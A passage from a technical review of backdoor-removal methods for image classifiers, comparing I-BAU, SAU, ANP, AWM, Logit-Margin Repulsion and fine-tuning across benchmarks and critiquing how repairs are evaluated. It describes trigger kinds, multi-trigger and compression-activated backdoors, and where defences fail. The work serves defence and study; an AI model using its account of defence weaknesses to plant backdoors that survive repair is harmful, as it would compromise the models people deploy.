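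Allowing larger perturbations makes the assumption hold again, but leaves the bound too loose to be useful. If every pixel value can change by 0.5, any picture can become a uniform grey. A model gives grey one label, which is wrong for at least eight of the nine non-target classes on CIFAR-10, so every possible model has an adversarial risk of at least 89%. The shared risk avoids this problem, because the repaired model can label grey differently from the original. But it fails at a still larger limit, where the search can turn a dog into a real picture of a ship. Both models would correctly label it "ship", SAU would count this as a shared mistake, and the update would train the repaired model not to recognise ships.

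Semantic triggers, where a whole object or scene activates the backdoor, need changes on that scale. Wei and colleagues call large changes an open problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning*, which proposes a later method called BI-BAU, also reports that current defences often fail against specific types of attack. I-BAU's success with the Hello Kitty replacement is encouraging, but it covers only one picture.

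### An experiment that would settle it

SAU differs from I-BAU in two ways: it uses a separate perturbation for each image, and it concentrates on shared mistakes. These choices can be made independently. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed additive trigger, the shared-mistakes version of the bound also holds with one universal perturbation. An experiment could therefore test all four combinations on the same backdoored models, using the same clean set, perturbation limit, optimiser and number of updates, with plain fine-tuning as a control. The triggers should include a fixed patch, a warp and an input-dependent pattern, with several models trained for each because I-BAU's results vary so much. If the universal versions removed the patch but not the other two, the objection that one perturbation can't stand for every trigger would be right. If they failed on all three, the fault would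 lie in the search for the perturbation.

A test that takes less compute would be enough to explain the 99.9%. A researcher who planted the patch can compare the loss that the patch and I-BAU's perturbation each cause on clean images. If the patch causes the higher loss and lies within the size limit, the search missed the worst case. If I-BAU's perturbation causes the higher loss, the search worked, and the network's worst universal perturbation was not the backdoor trigger.

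## How much clean data and what kind of network masking needs

A defender can also use I-BAU's search for a universal perturbation to decide which parts of the network to mask. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Shuwen Chai and Jinghui Chen propose Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), which combines that search with masks like ANP's. They developed it after finding that ANP fails when the clean set is tiny or when the network is small.

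### Where ANP breaks down

ANP relies on neuron perturbations that push clean images towards the target class. Chai and Chen checked this on networks with a BadNets patch and class 8 as the target. With a large clean set, the perturbed network predicted class 8 far more often than any other class. With only 10 images, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The search then has to cause errors on only ten images, and a network with thousands of neurons can probably be perturbed in many ways that do this without activating the backdoor. With those 10 images, ANP left an ASR of 32.83% and reduced accuracy from 87.83% to 60.35%.

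The other failure occurred in a small VGG with six convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation. No pruning threshold gave both a low ASR and high accuracy. More data didn't help much. With 5,000 clean images, ANP lowered the VGG's accuracy from 86.14% to 68.16%, averaged over five attacks, while ResNet-18 lost only about two points.

In a convolutional network, ANP's "neuron" is a whole channel, one filter applied across the image. The small VGG has 448 channels in its convolutional layers, while ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons. The VGG's second layer has only 32 channels, each with 288 weights. Setting one channel's mask to zero switches off all 288 of its weights and removes a thirty-second of the next layer's input. If that channel detects both the trigger and ordinary edges, ANP can't remove the trigger detection without also removing the edge detection.

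The accuracy lost to masking depends on the task as well as the network. On the GTSRB road signs, ANP with one image per class lowered the same VGG's accuracy only from 98.17% to 96.82%. It was weaker at removing the backdoor, leaving an average ASR of 17.55% over six attacks. The VGG apparently has more channels than it needs for road signs, but not for CIFAR-10 photographs.

### A mask for every weight

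AWM gives each of the network's $d$ weights its own mask. Let $L(m\odot\theta,\Delta)$ be the average loss of the masked network on the clean set when every image has $\Delta$ added to it. AWM solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot\theta,0)+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}L(m\odot\theta,\Delta)+\gamma\|m\|_1\Big].$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images. The second replaces ANP's perturbed neurons with a universal perturbation of the image, like I-BAU's. The third is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the masks, which favours small ones. It matters most for a weight that affects neither of the first two terms, because nothing else acts on that weight's mask.

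The $L_1$ norm of $\Delta$ is the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the pixel values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has an $L_1$ norm of 27, and the Trojan watermark has one of about 115. The default bound $\tau$ is 1,000, which is large for an image with 3,072 values.

To see what the search adds, suppose a single neuron outputs $u-4s$, where $u$ is a real feature, equal to 1 in this image, and $s$ is the brightness of a corner pixel. The pixel is dark in the clean image ($s=0$) and bright with the trigger ($s=1$). The margin for the correct class is the neuron's output minus 0.5.

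| State of the neuron | Clean margin | Triggered margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mask | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Whole neuron removed | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mask of 0 on the pixel's weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mask of 0.1 on the pixel's weight | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Only masking the single weight repairs the network without harming it. That weight can't be identified from the clean image, because the pixel is dark there and its weight contributes nothing to the loss. ANP's search can't find it either, since rescaling the neuron by up to 40% keeps the clean margin between 0.1 and 0.9. Once AWM's inner step finds a $\Delta$ that brightens the corner, the loss depends on the pixel's weight and the outer step lowers its mask. A mask of 0.1 is enough, so AWM can keep fractional masks and doesn't need ANP's final threshold.

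AWM starts with every mask at 1. In the tests with one image per class, it repeated the following round 100 times:

1. Set $\Delta$ to zero.
2. Take ten gradient steps in $\Delta$ that raise the loss on the altered images, then scale $\Delta$ down if its norm exceeds $\tau$.
3. Hold $\Delta$ fixed and take ten gradient steps in the masks that lower the full objective, clipping the masks to between 0 and 1 after each step.

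The printed algorithm has the wrong sign in both updates. It subtracts the gradient from $\Delta$, which would make the altered images easier to classify, and adds the gradient to the masks, which would make the network worse. The stated objective requires

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta+\eta_1\nabla_\Delta L_{\text{inner}},\qquad m\leftarrow m-\eta_2\nabla_m L_{\text{outer}},$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the step sizes, $L_{\text{inner}}$ is the loss on the altered images, and $L_{\text{outer}}$ is the full objective. The preprint and the conference version contain the same error. The experiments can't have used the printed signs, because the repaired networks would have lost nearly all their accuracy.

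The settings are also worth checking when reproducing the results. The paper's defaults are an $\alpha$ of 0.9 and a $\tau$ of 1,000, but the ten-image BadNets example in the accompanying code, *AWM* (Chai and Chen), uses 0.99 and 100.

### From 5,000 images to ten

For the main comparison, Chai and Chen poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and repaired each network with smaller and smaller clean sets. The smallest had one image per class, which they varied by mirroring and cropping. They left images of the target class in the test set, so chance-level ASR is about 10%, and they count any ASR below 15% as a success. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for ResNet-18, averaged over five attacks: the BadNets square, the two Trojan triggers and the two invisible patterns. Before repair, accuracy averaged 88.17% and ASR 99.47%.

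| Clean images | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 85.94 / 17.33 | 85.84 / 10.59 | 86.95 / 11.42 |
| 500 | 83.50 / 20.32 | 81.22 / 16.00 | 85.15 / 10.58 |
| 200 | 83.07 / 27.44 | 78.33 / 56.77 | 84.50 / 12.13 |
| 100 | 79.37 / 23.72 | 74.14 / 78.22 | 83.37 / 11.09 |
| 50 | 72.63 / 12.80 | 63.23 / 95.26 | 78.93 / 11.98 |
| 10 | 61.92 / 36.17 | 59.21 / 95.75 | 75.11 / 9.83 |

With 5,000 clean images there is little reason to prefer AWM to I-BAU. Below 500, I-BAU stops removing most of the backdoors, while AWM's average ASR stays near chance. The lack of data still lowers AWM's accuracy, by 13 points with ten images. Chai and Chen call this drop minimal, which understates it.

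ANP's averages hide large differences between triggers. It removed the BadNets patch backdoor with as few as 50 images, but the Trojan watermark still had an ASR of 38.48% even with 5,000. The watermark's ASR fell from 61.64% with 100 images to 9.33% with 50, but accuracy also fell by more than five points. The extra pruning may have broken the backdoor along with other functions.

On the small VGG, I-BAU did as well as AWM with 500 or more images. With 50 images, AWM had an accuracy of 73.30% and an ASR of 16.28%, compared with 70.96% and 54.62% for I-BAU. ANP's accuracy was 47.91%. AWM's average ASR is above chance because of one invisible trigger, the $\ell_0$ pattern, which still had an ASR of 45.36% after AWM.

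Tests of I-BAU on this kind of VGG gave different results. Zeng and colleagues used 100 images to lower the watermark's ASR to 4.00%, while Chai and Chen measured 30.25%. The backdoors weren't the same, since Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set.

Chai and Chen also tried two compact networks, ShuffleNet V2 and MobileNet V2, with one image per class. They left I-BAU out of this test. Each cell again gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

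| Attack | ShuffleNet, ANP | ShuffleNet, AWM | MobileNet, ANP | MobileNet, AWM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blended noise | 44.15 / 32.51 | 69.75 / 2.69 | 51.95 / 85.33 | 67.87 / 2.10 |
| Clean-label | 62.47 / 6.53 | 70.33 / 2.19 | 57.65 / 22.09 | 66.68 / 9.70 |
| WaNet | 64.39 / 4.77 | 76.35 / 7.49 | 75.31 / 18.97 | 74.29 / 8.92 |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 72.58 / 10.03 | 75.81 / 9.73 | 79.28 / 10.33 | 80.97 / 13.38 |

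AWM's advantage is clearest on the blended noise. It is smaller against WaNet, where ANP kept slightly more accuracy on MobileNet. The baseline for the all-to-all attack is again about 2%, not 10%, so AWM's ASR of 13.38% on MobileNet suggests that part of the backdoor remains.

Even AWM lost almost 19 points of accuracy on MobileNet, on average. Chai and Chen suggest that ANP's performance may depend more on a network's depth than on its number of weights, since ANP fell less far behind on these two networks than on the VGG. But the attacks also changed between the two tests, which could help explain the difference.

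The trade-off is different on the road signs in GTSRB, where one image per class means 43 images. ANP kept ResNet-18 more accurate, at 97.44% against AWM's 94.49%, but AWM was better at removing the backdoor, with an average ASR of 3.82% against ANP's 14.76%. A defender mainly concerned about the backdoor would choose AWM here.

An attacker who knows that AWM looks for one $\Delta$ at a time might plant several triggers. Chai and Chen put three into a ShuffleNet. After a repair with ten images, the separate ASRs were 13.54%, 10.34% and 16.21%. They suppose that once the masks suppress the most prominent trigger, the search moves on to the next. They also report a combined ASR of 8.47%, counting an attack as successful if any trigger works, but this can't be right because the combined rate can't be lower than any of the separate rates.

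### Which part of AWM does the work

Chai and Chen rebuilt AWM from ANP one component at a time. These are averages over the same five attacks on ResNet-18 with ten images:

| Method | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| ANP | 60.50% | 36.48% |
| Soft weight masks, with perturbed weights | 66.78% | 12.41% |
| Soft weight masks, with a trigger search | 75.70% | 11.83% |
| Full AWM, with the sparsity penalty | 75.11% | 9.83% |

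The ANP row differs slightly from the earlier one because the paper gives two results for ANP against BadNets with ten images.

Without the trigger search, replacing neuron masks with soft weight masks removed most of the backdoor behaviour on average, even though the method still perturbed the network and not the image. The averages therefore don't support Chai and Chen's reason for adding the search, which was that perturbing the network seemed not to reveal the backdoor when data was scarce. The search mainly helped preserve accuracy, which was almost nine points higher with it. It isn't clear whether the lower ASR came from masking individual weights or from allowing fractional masks, because both changed at once.

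The effect of the sparsity penalty is harder to judge because two of the paper's tables give different results for AWM without it, using the same objective, attack and ten images. Against BadNets, accuracy without the penalty is 80.38% in one table and 66.32% in the other. The full method reaches 76.46%, so the penalty lowers accuracy by about four points relative to the first figure and raises it by about ten relative to the second.

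Without a limit on the size of $\Delta$, average accuracy fell to 63.58% and the ASR rose to 20.55%. Limiting the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) worked almost as well as limiting the $L_1$ norm. This is unsurprising, because AWM enforces the $L_1$ bound by multiplying all of $\Delta$ by one factor, which doesn't turn a diffuse pattern into a small patch. Chai and Chen recommend a bound between 50 and 1,000 for images of this size and prefer the lower end, since accuracy fell as the bound grew.

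### Eleven million masks and ten images

Wu and Wang say ANP needs little data because it learns few masks. On ResNet-18, AWM learns about 11 million masks, compared with ANP's 4,810, yet it does better with less data. A method with so many masks would usually be expected to overfit, fitting the ten images but failing on new ones.

It does in one respect, since accuracy falls by 13 points. The ASR stays low, probably because the ten images provide much more information about the backdoor than about the clean task. The same $\Delta$ appears on all ten, so each image gives evidence about the weights that respond to it. But the ten photographs show only a few of the features that the network needs to classify other ships and dogs.

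The masks are also more constrained than their number suggests. They start at 1 and can only shrink, so AWM can weaken a connection but can't strengthen one or reverse its sign. I-BAU can change the same weights in either direction, so it could learn to classify ten altered images correctly by building new connections while leaving the backdoor in place. This would explain its ASR of 95.75%, although the cause could also be that I-BAU lacks AWM's separate term for clean images or bounds $\Delta$ differently. Running AWM with masks that can take any value would test the explanation directly.

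AWM may not need most of its masks. Chai and Chen tested masking one convolutional layer of the small VGG at a time, using 100 images. They describe the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the figures for the full method match those for their all-to-all attack on GTSRB.

| Masked layers | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| All six | 95.15% | 5.38% |
| First only | 93.75% | 3.34% |
| Second only | 96.27% | 7.25% |
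| Third only | 96.54% | 9.60% |
| Fourth only | 96.98% | 23.71% |
| Fifth only | 97.65% | 47.83% |
| Sixth only | 97.37% | 60.19% |

The first layer has only 864 weights. Masking these alone lowered the ASR further than masking the whole network did, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Wu and Wang had also found that pruning worked best in an early layer of a small network. Both results are for simple triggers, and a backdoor that responds to a whole object might depend more on later layers.

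The number of masks is not a large burden, because each step has to run the whole network anyway. When the repair is finished, the defender can multiply the masks into the weights, so the network is no slower to use. But the defender gives up ANP's short list of suspicious neurons, a few hundred in ResNet-18, which someone could inspect or physically remove to make the network smaller.

Later methods with one mask per neuron also reportedly need few images. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) omits the adversarial search and trains the masks on blends of clean images. The masks start at 1 and can't fall below a limit set for each layer, so the method weakens neurons without removing any. According to its paper, the method can work with one image per class. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it used 5% of the training data, about 25 images per class, because a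 smaller set would have reduced accuracy.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) looks for a mask that removes the backdoor and keeps the ordinary functions, and whose inverse does the reverse. The method has no triggered images, so like SAU it looks for shared adversarial examples, but these are shared between the original network and the inversely masked one. Chai and Chen found that ANP's sensitive neurons need not belong to the backdoor, and this method addresses that weakness. The paper reports that the method remains robust with limited data.

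### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) first identifies the target class and then makes it harder for the network to choose that class. The method works with logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. It needs neither a trigger search nor masks inside the network.

To find the backdoor's target class, the defender trains a copy of the network to give wrong answers on clean images until its accuracy is close to random guessing. This damages the network's ordinary functions more than it damages the backdoor. The defender then suspects the class with the highest average log-probability, and Yang and colleagues report that this was the correct class in all their tests.

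Call that class $c$ and let $z_j$ be the logit for class $j$. For each clean image from another class, the main loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+m_1\big).$$

It is zero only if the logit for class $c$ is at least $m_1$ (3 by default) below the highest logit. Suppose a picture of a dog has a logit of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "aeroplane", the target. A trigger that adds 2.5 to the "aeroplane" logit changes the answer. After training has lowered that logit to 3, the same trigger raises it only to 5.5, so the answer stays "dog". A stronger trigger could still change the answer, so the method also relies on training to weaken the trigger's effect.

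Two more losses protect ordinary accuracy: the usual classification loss on images from outside the target class, and a loss that applies when the correct class doesn't score at least 0.5 higher than every other class. Training on these losses can make the network forget the target class. The defender therefore removes the final-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most, and fine-tunes the rest on all the clean images. The removal is meant to stop the fine-tuning from restoring the backdoor.

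On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the new method lowered the average ASR over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53% and reduced accuracy by half a point. On the same networks, I-BAU left the average ASR at 15.94% and reduced accuracy by more than five points. On ImageNet, where images are much larger, the new method lowered the average ASR over seven attacks to 0.68%. These tests used 1% clean data, which for CIFAR-10 could mean 500 images or 100, because the paper describes the 1% once as a share of the training set and once as a share of the test set.

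Yang and colleagues claim that 0.1% is enough, and in one experiment they used even less data. With ten CIFAR-10 images, the ASR on ResNet-18, the only network tested this way, was about 0.5% for both a BadNets patch and an invisible learned trigger. They tested only one backdoored vision transformer, an image model with the same kind of layers as language models, and repaired it with more data. Its ASR fell from 99.82% to 0.91%, and its accuracy from 94.33% to 92.58%. Since the method prunes only the final layer, it doesn't need the batch normalisation through which ANP usually applies its masks.

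The tests also include backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network. One had an ASR of 0.40% in the full network and 99.99% after ordinary pruning removed half of the network. Repairing the network before pruning reduced the later ASR to 1.54%, compared with 76.17% for I-BAU.

Logit-Margin Repulsion thus reduces the need for clean data and batch normalisation, but it always picks exactly one target class, which reintroduces a single-target assumption that I-BAU and AWM avoid. It has no obvious way to handle an all-to-all attack, and the tests don't include one. The tests also leave out ANP and AWM, so we don't know whether it beats AWM with one image per class.

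## How the methods fare in independent comparisons

Most of the figures so far come from researchers testing their own method against competing methods they set up themselves. When researchers with less at stake run the tests, the rankings often change. I-BAU and ANP work well against many attacks on small images, but both can do badly with the wrong settings, and fine-pruning, a method from 2018, sometimes outperforms them.

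### BackdoorBench

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences in *BackdoorBench*, using four datasets, four networks and poison ratios from 0.1% to 10%. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 combinations in the full grid. Their comparison is independent for I-BAU and ANP but not for SAU, because three of SAU's four authors also worked on the benchmark. Their discussion of the results doesn't cover SAU.

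They score each repair by its defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[1+\max(0,\text{fall in ASR})-\max(0,\text{fall in clean accuracy})\big].$$

A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect repair of a backdoor that always worked scores 1. A repair that lowers the ASR from 100% to 10% but accuracy from 94% to 10% scores 0.53, hardly better than doing nothing. Most defences scored well against BadNets, but the blended trigger, which is about as old, was much harder to remove on all four datasets. Most defences also scored far lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

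A backdoor can become easier to remove when more of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the ASR left by plain fine-tuning first rose with the poison ratio and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this in one clean-label attack. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. This difference may be specific to clean-label attacks, because 10% of CIFAR-10 is an entire class. At that ratio, every target-class image in the training set carries the trigger, so the network has to learn to recognize clean ones during fine-tuning.

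ANP and I-BAU did fairly well at all five poison ratios, except against a few attacks. Changing I-BAU's main setting had little effect on its accuracy or ASR, while changing ANP's pruning setting had a very strong effect on both. The settings test covered only BadNets and the blended trigger, on one network and one dataset, so I-BAU's settings may matter more elsewhere.

### Default settings on harder datasets

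In a larger review, I-BAU did much worse. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They left every defence at the default settings in its published code. The tests included I-BAU and attention distillation, but not ANP, SAU or plain fine-tuning.

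These are their averages on CIFAR-100, in percent, over several attacks and four networks:

| Poison ratio | Accuracy, I-BAU | ASR, I-BAU | Accuracy, attention distillation | ASR, attention distillation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 39.6 | 0.6 | 68.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 39.4 | 24.6 | 65.1 | 32.0 |
| 1% | 40.2 | 24.6 | 64.5 | 33.2 |
| 5% | 38.6 | 25.9 | 61.8 | 20.5 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.2 | 62.1 | 25.0 |

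The most worrying result for I-BAU is in the first row, where the networks had no backdoor and I-BAU still left them almost 30 points less accurate than attention distillation did. A defender who isn't sure whether a model has a backdoor therefore risks losing that accuracy with no benefit.

On ImageNet-1K, both methods reduced accuracy to almost zero. The only defence that worked there, Metasift, filters the data before training, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. I-BAU was one of the three most consistent, but on ImageNet-1K it achieved this by destroying the network's accuracy.

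Rankings based on a single run could also easily change if the test were repeated. Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half.

Default settings are a harsh test because developers usually choose them for the datasets in their own paper. Over 73% of the surveyed defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences, but consider defaults the only fair and realistic choice. As they point out, a defender without triggered images can't tune for a low attack success rate, but such a defender can still see accuracy fall to zero and would try a gentler setting.

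### Is ordinary fine-tuning enough?

Fine-tuning the whole network may be a simpler alternative to these fragile, elaborate methods. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, argue that it removes backdoors if the learning rate is right. Because a large rate makes the network forget the trigger and a small one preserves its accuracy, their "super-fine-tuning" repeatedly raises the rate from a low base to a high peak and lowers it again. After about ten epochs, it switches to a lower peak.

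On CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a blended trigger from 99.7% to 8.2% and left accuracy at 93.7%, using about five minutes of GPU time. A user who adapts a pre-trained network to a new task has to fine-tune it anyway, so the repair adds no extra work. In one such case, ordinary fine-tuning took 100 epochs to reduce the ASR of BadNets from 94.5% to 22.1%, while super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% in three.

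But Sha and colleagues concede that ordinary fine-tuning, without the special schedule, doesn't always work on a model that the user means to deploy as it is. For that case they also give the defender a clean version of the model's entire training set. The other methods use a few per cent of it or less, and a defender who has all of it could train a new model instead, though that would take longer.

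The amount of clean data matters because a high learning rate damages ordinary functions too, and the network needs examples to relearn them. With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang's strong fine-tuning removed the input-aware backdoor (IAB) but lowered accuracy by nine points. The method became unreliable with 50 images.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study, compares fine-tuning directly with the other methods. The researchers tested six methods on the same backdoored networks, using the same clean images, 5% of the training set. One of the six, D3, pushes the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values. They ran each repair three times on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and saved the network at several settings or stages. The table shows how many of each method's nine repairs per attack reached an ASR of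 10% or less at one or more of those settings or stages. The last column gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for networks attacked with BadNets.

| Method | BadNets | WaNet | IAB | Accuracy change, BadNets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 9 | 6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 9 | 9 | 9 | +0.1 |
| Attention distillation | 9 | 5 | 0 | −5.1 |
| ANP | 9 | 9 | 9 | −1.1 |
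| I-BAU | 9 | 8 | 7 | −2.6 |
| D3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −2.6 |

Fine-tuning works very well against a simple patch trigger but failed every time against IAB. This isn't a fair test of super-fine-tuning, because Song and colleagues varied only the number of epochs, and the learning rate started at 0.01 and then fell. Wu and Wang's result suggests that a higher rate would have removed IAB but reduced accuracy. So Sha and colleagues' claim is best supported for defenders with plenty of clean data.

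Fine-pruning's perfect record is surprising, given how badly it did in several earlier comparisons. Fine-tuning alone never removed IAB here, so the pruning beforehand apparently made the difference. Song and colleagues tried removing from 10% to 95% of the channels and could pick whichever share worked for each repair.

The ranking also depends on the network. The figures above are for two versions of ResNet18. On CIFAR-100 with VGG19, fine-tuning did remove IAB, and accuracy rose by 4.59 points. I-BAU failed in all three attempts. Attention distillation, which did well on CIFAR-100 in Abad and colleagues' tests, comes last here.

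### When the clean set comes from somewhere else

Nearly all these tests take the clean set from the same collection as the training data, but someone who has downloaded a model may have to gather their own pictures. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*. Wei is also the lead author of the SAU paper, so SAU's results here aren't independent. The test did not include I-BAU.

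Each clean set was 5% the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The first consisted of original training images that the researchers had held back. Others contained images with altered brightness, images from a generative model, or photographs from ImageNet shrunk to the right size. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent, after repairing a network with a BadNets backdoor:

| Clean set | ANP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
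|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Held back | 89.03 / 1.28 | 88.72 / 1.90 | 90.20 / 1.22 | 86.79 / 0.68 |
| Altered brightness | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.58 / 1.73 |
| Generated | 88.44 / 0.46 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 88.50 / 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 82.74 / 0.00 | 76.42 / 1.67 | 79.66 / 0.80 | 79.87 / 0.78 |

The backdoor disappeared with every clean set, but with the ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by 12 points after fine-tuning and by six after ANP. ANP probably did less damage because it can only switch neurons off, so it changes the network less. Accuracy fell much further on Tiny ImageNet, where the network classified only 15.39% of clean images correctly after FT-SAM had used generated images to remove the BadNets backdoor.

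Fine-tuning on images that the network had seen in training preserved accuracy best, but it sometimes failed to remove the blended-trigger backdoor. Unfamiliar images change the weights more, which can help remove a backdoor but can also remove things the user wants to keep.

Wei and colleagues propose adjusting the clean images before fine-tuning. Their method changes each pixel value by up to 0.1 so that the backdoored network classifies the image more confidently as its correct label. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06% on ImageNet and from 15.39% to 39.62% on Tiny ImageNet. The adjustment could add the trigger to images from the target class, since the trigger would also make the network more confident in that label. Wei and colleagues report no sign of this in the adjusted images, and they keep the limit on pixel changes small partly to prevent it.

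### What average accuracy can hide

Even when accuracy stays the same, a repair may have broken something. Suppose a defender tests a model on ten images before and after a repair:

| | Aeroplanes correct | Ships correct | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before repair | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% |
| After repair | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 80% |

The model now misses two aeroplanes that it used to recognise, but it also recognises two ships that it used to miss, so its average accuracy is unchanged. The model is worse for a user who mainly needs to recognise aeroplanes.

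Song and colleagues measured this effect class by class. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the test images, then the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A=\sum_c w_c\big(A_c^{\text{after}}-A_c^{\text{before}}\big).$$

Gains in one class can cancel losses in another, and a loss in a single class counts for little when there are many classes. They therefore also report the largest loss in any class. These are some of their results, averaged over the successful repairs, in percentage points:

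| Repair | Overall change | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10, WaNet | +0.93 | 0.75 |
| Fine-pruning, CIFAR-100, IAB | +5.17 | 9.67 |
| D3, CIFAR-100, IAB | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| I-BAU, GTSRB, IAB | +0.69 | 25.19 |
| ANP, CIFAR-100, BadNets | −1.91 | 52.00 |

In all three repetitions of the ANP case, the class that lost accuracy was the attacker's target. ANP probably removed some neurons that also helped the network recognise real members of that class. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the test images, so losing 52 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about half a point.

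However, a defender can't check only the suspected target class, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target was never the most damaged class. The methods also tended to damage different classes. For a typical pair of methods, only about a fifth of the classes badly damaged by either were badly damaged by both.

Some of these losses may have little to do with removing a backdoor. Any retraining changes a few predictions, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. A loss of nine or ten points on CIFAR-100 could be mostly this, but a loss of 52 could not. Running the same repairs on a clean network would show how much loss to expect. Comparing accuracy by class also misses changes within a class. If the repaired model fails on one aeroplane it used to recognise but recognises another it used to miss, the class score stays the same. Defenders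 can count such cases themselves, since they need only the two versions of the model and clean images that played no part in the repair.

### Choosing a setting without the trigger

For each method, Song and colleagues discarded every version of the network with an ASR above 10% and kept the most accurate of the rest. They chose among nine stopping points from 1 to 100 epochs for fine-tuning, seven from 1 to 10 rounds for I-BAU, and eight pruning thresholds for ANP. No defender could choose settings this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. The results therefore show what each method can do when the person choosing its setting has the trigger.

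Without the ASR, the defender can only follow the second half of the rule and keep the most accurate version. This is risky because that version is often one that the repair has hardly changed. Wu and Wang's own tests of ANP included a case where accuracy and ASR rose together. BackdoorBench's pruning rule instead removes as many neurons as an accuracy limit allows, but pruning can still stop before it reaches the backdoor neurons.

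Tuned and untuned results can differ greatly. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left accuracy at about 39% with the default settings Abad and colleagues used. In Song and colleagues' main tests, it lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points from a starting accuracy between 64% and 70%, and with other target classes by at most 5.4 points. The networks and attacks also differed, but the learning rate may explain much of the gap. Song and colleagues used 0.0001, while the example in I-BAU's published code uses 0.001. A defender's results will probably fall between those of the two studies.

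Defenders could plant a backdoor of their own in a copy of the suspect model. Because they know its trigger, they could test which settings remove it and choose the mildest. The attacker's backdoor might need a stronger setting, especially if its trigger is of a different kind, so it would be sensible to plant several backdoors and use a somewhat stronger setting than the tests require. This takes more computing time, but it lets defenders base the setting on measurements instead of guessing.

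### What a fair comparison would fix in advance

Researchers should fix the rule for choosing settings before they compare methods. The rule should use only information a defender would have, and every method should get the same number of tuning attempts. Every comparison should include fine-tuning, with its learning rate tuned as carefully as the new method's settings. Otherwise, a new method may score better only because the method it was compared with was poorly tuned.

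All methods should then repair the same backdoored networks with the same clean images, as in Song and colleagues' study. But they trained only one backdoored network for each combination of dataset, network, attack and target, so their repetitions measure how much the repair varies but not how much the backdoor does. Training several networks independently for each attack would measure both. The tests should include at least one dataset with many classes, a network without batch normalisation, a set of clean images from another source, and some networks with no backdoor.

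The researchers should also decide beforehand which numbers to report. Besides accuracy and ASR, these should include the largest loss of accuracy in any class and the share of triggered images that the repaired network classifies correctly. Each method should also face an attacker who knows fully how it works. Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed had faced one.

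## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

A low attack success rate after a repair can mean that the repair erased the backdoor from the weights, or only that it blocked the path by which the original trigger activated the backdoor. The usual test can't distinguish these cases because the original trigger no longer works in either.

A backdoor with two parts shows why the difference matters. An early layer passes on the trigger's signal with strength $g$, and a later layer turns that signal into a higher score for the target class with strength $s$, so the trigger adds $g\times s$ to the score.

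| Network | $g$ | $s$ | Score added by the trigger | Score added if $g$ rises by 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoored | 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Repaired, backdoor erased | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Repaired, backdoor blocked | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

A slightly different trigger or more training might raise $g$. Training would raise it much faster in the blocked network, because the gradient with respect to $g$ equals $s$, which is 100 times larger there. ANP's masks could easily produce a blocked network, since they switch off some neurons and leave the rest unchanged.

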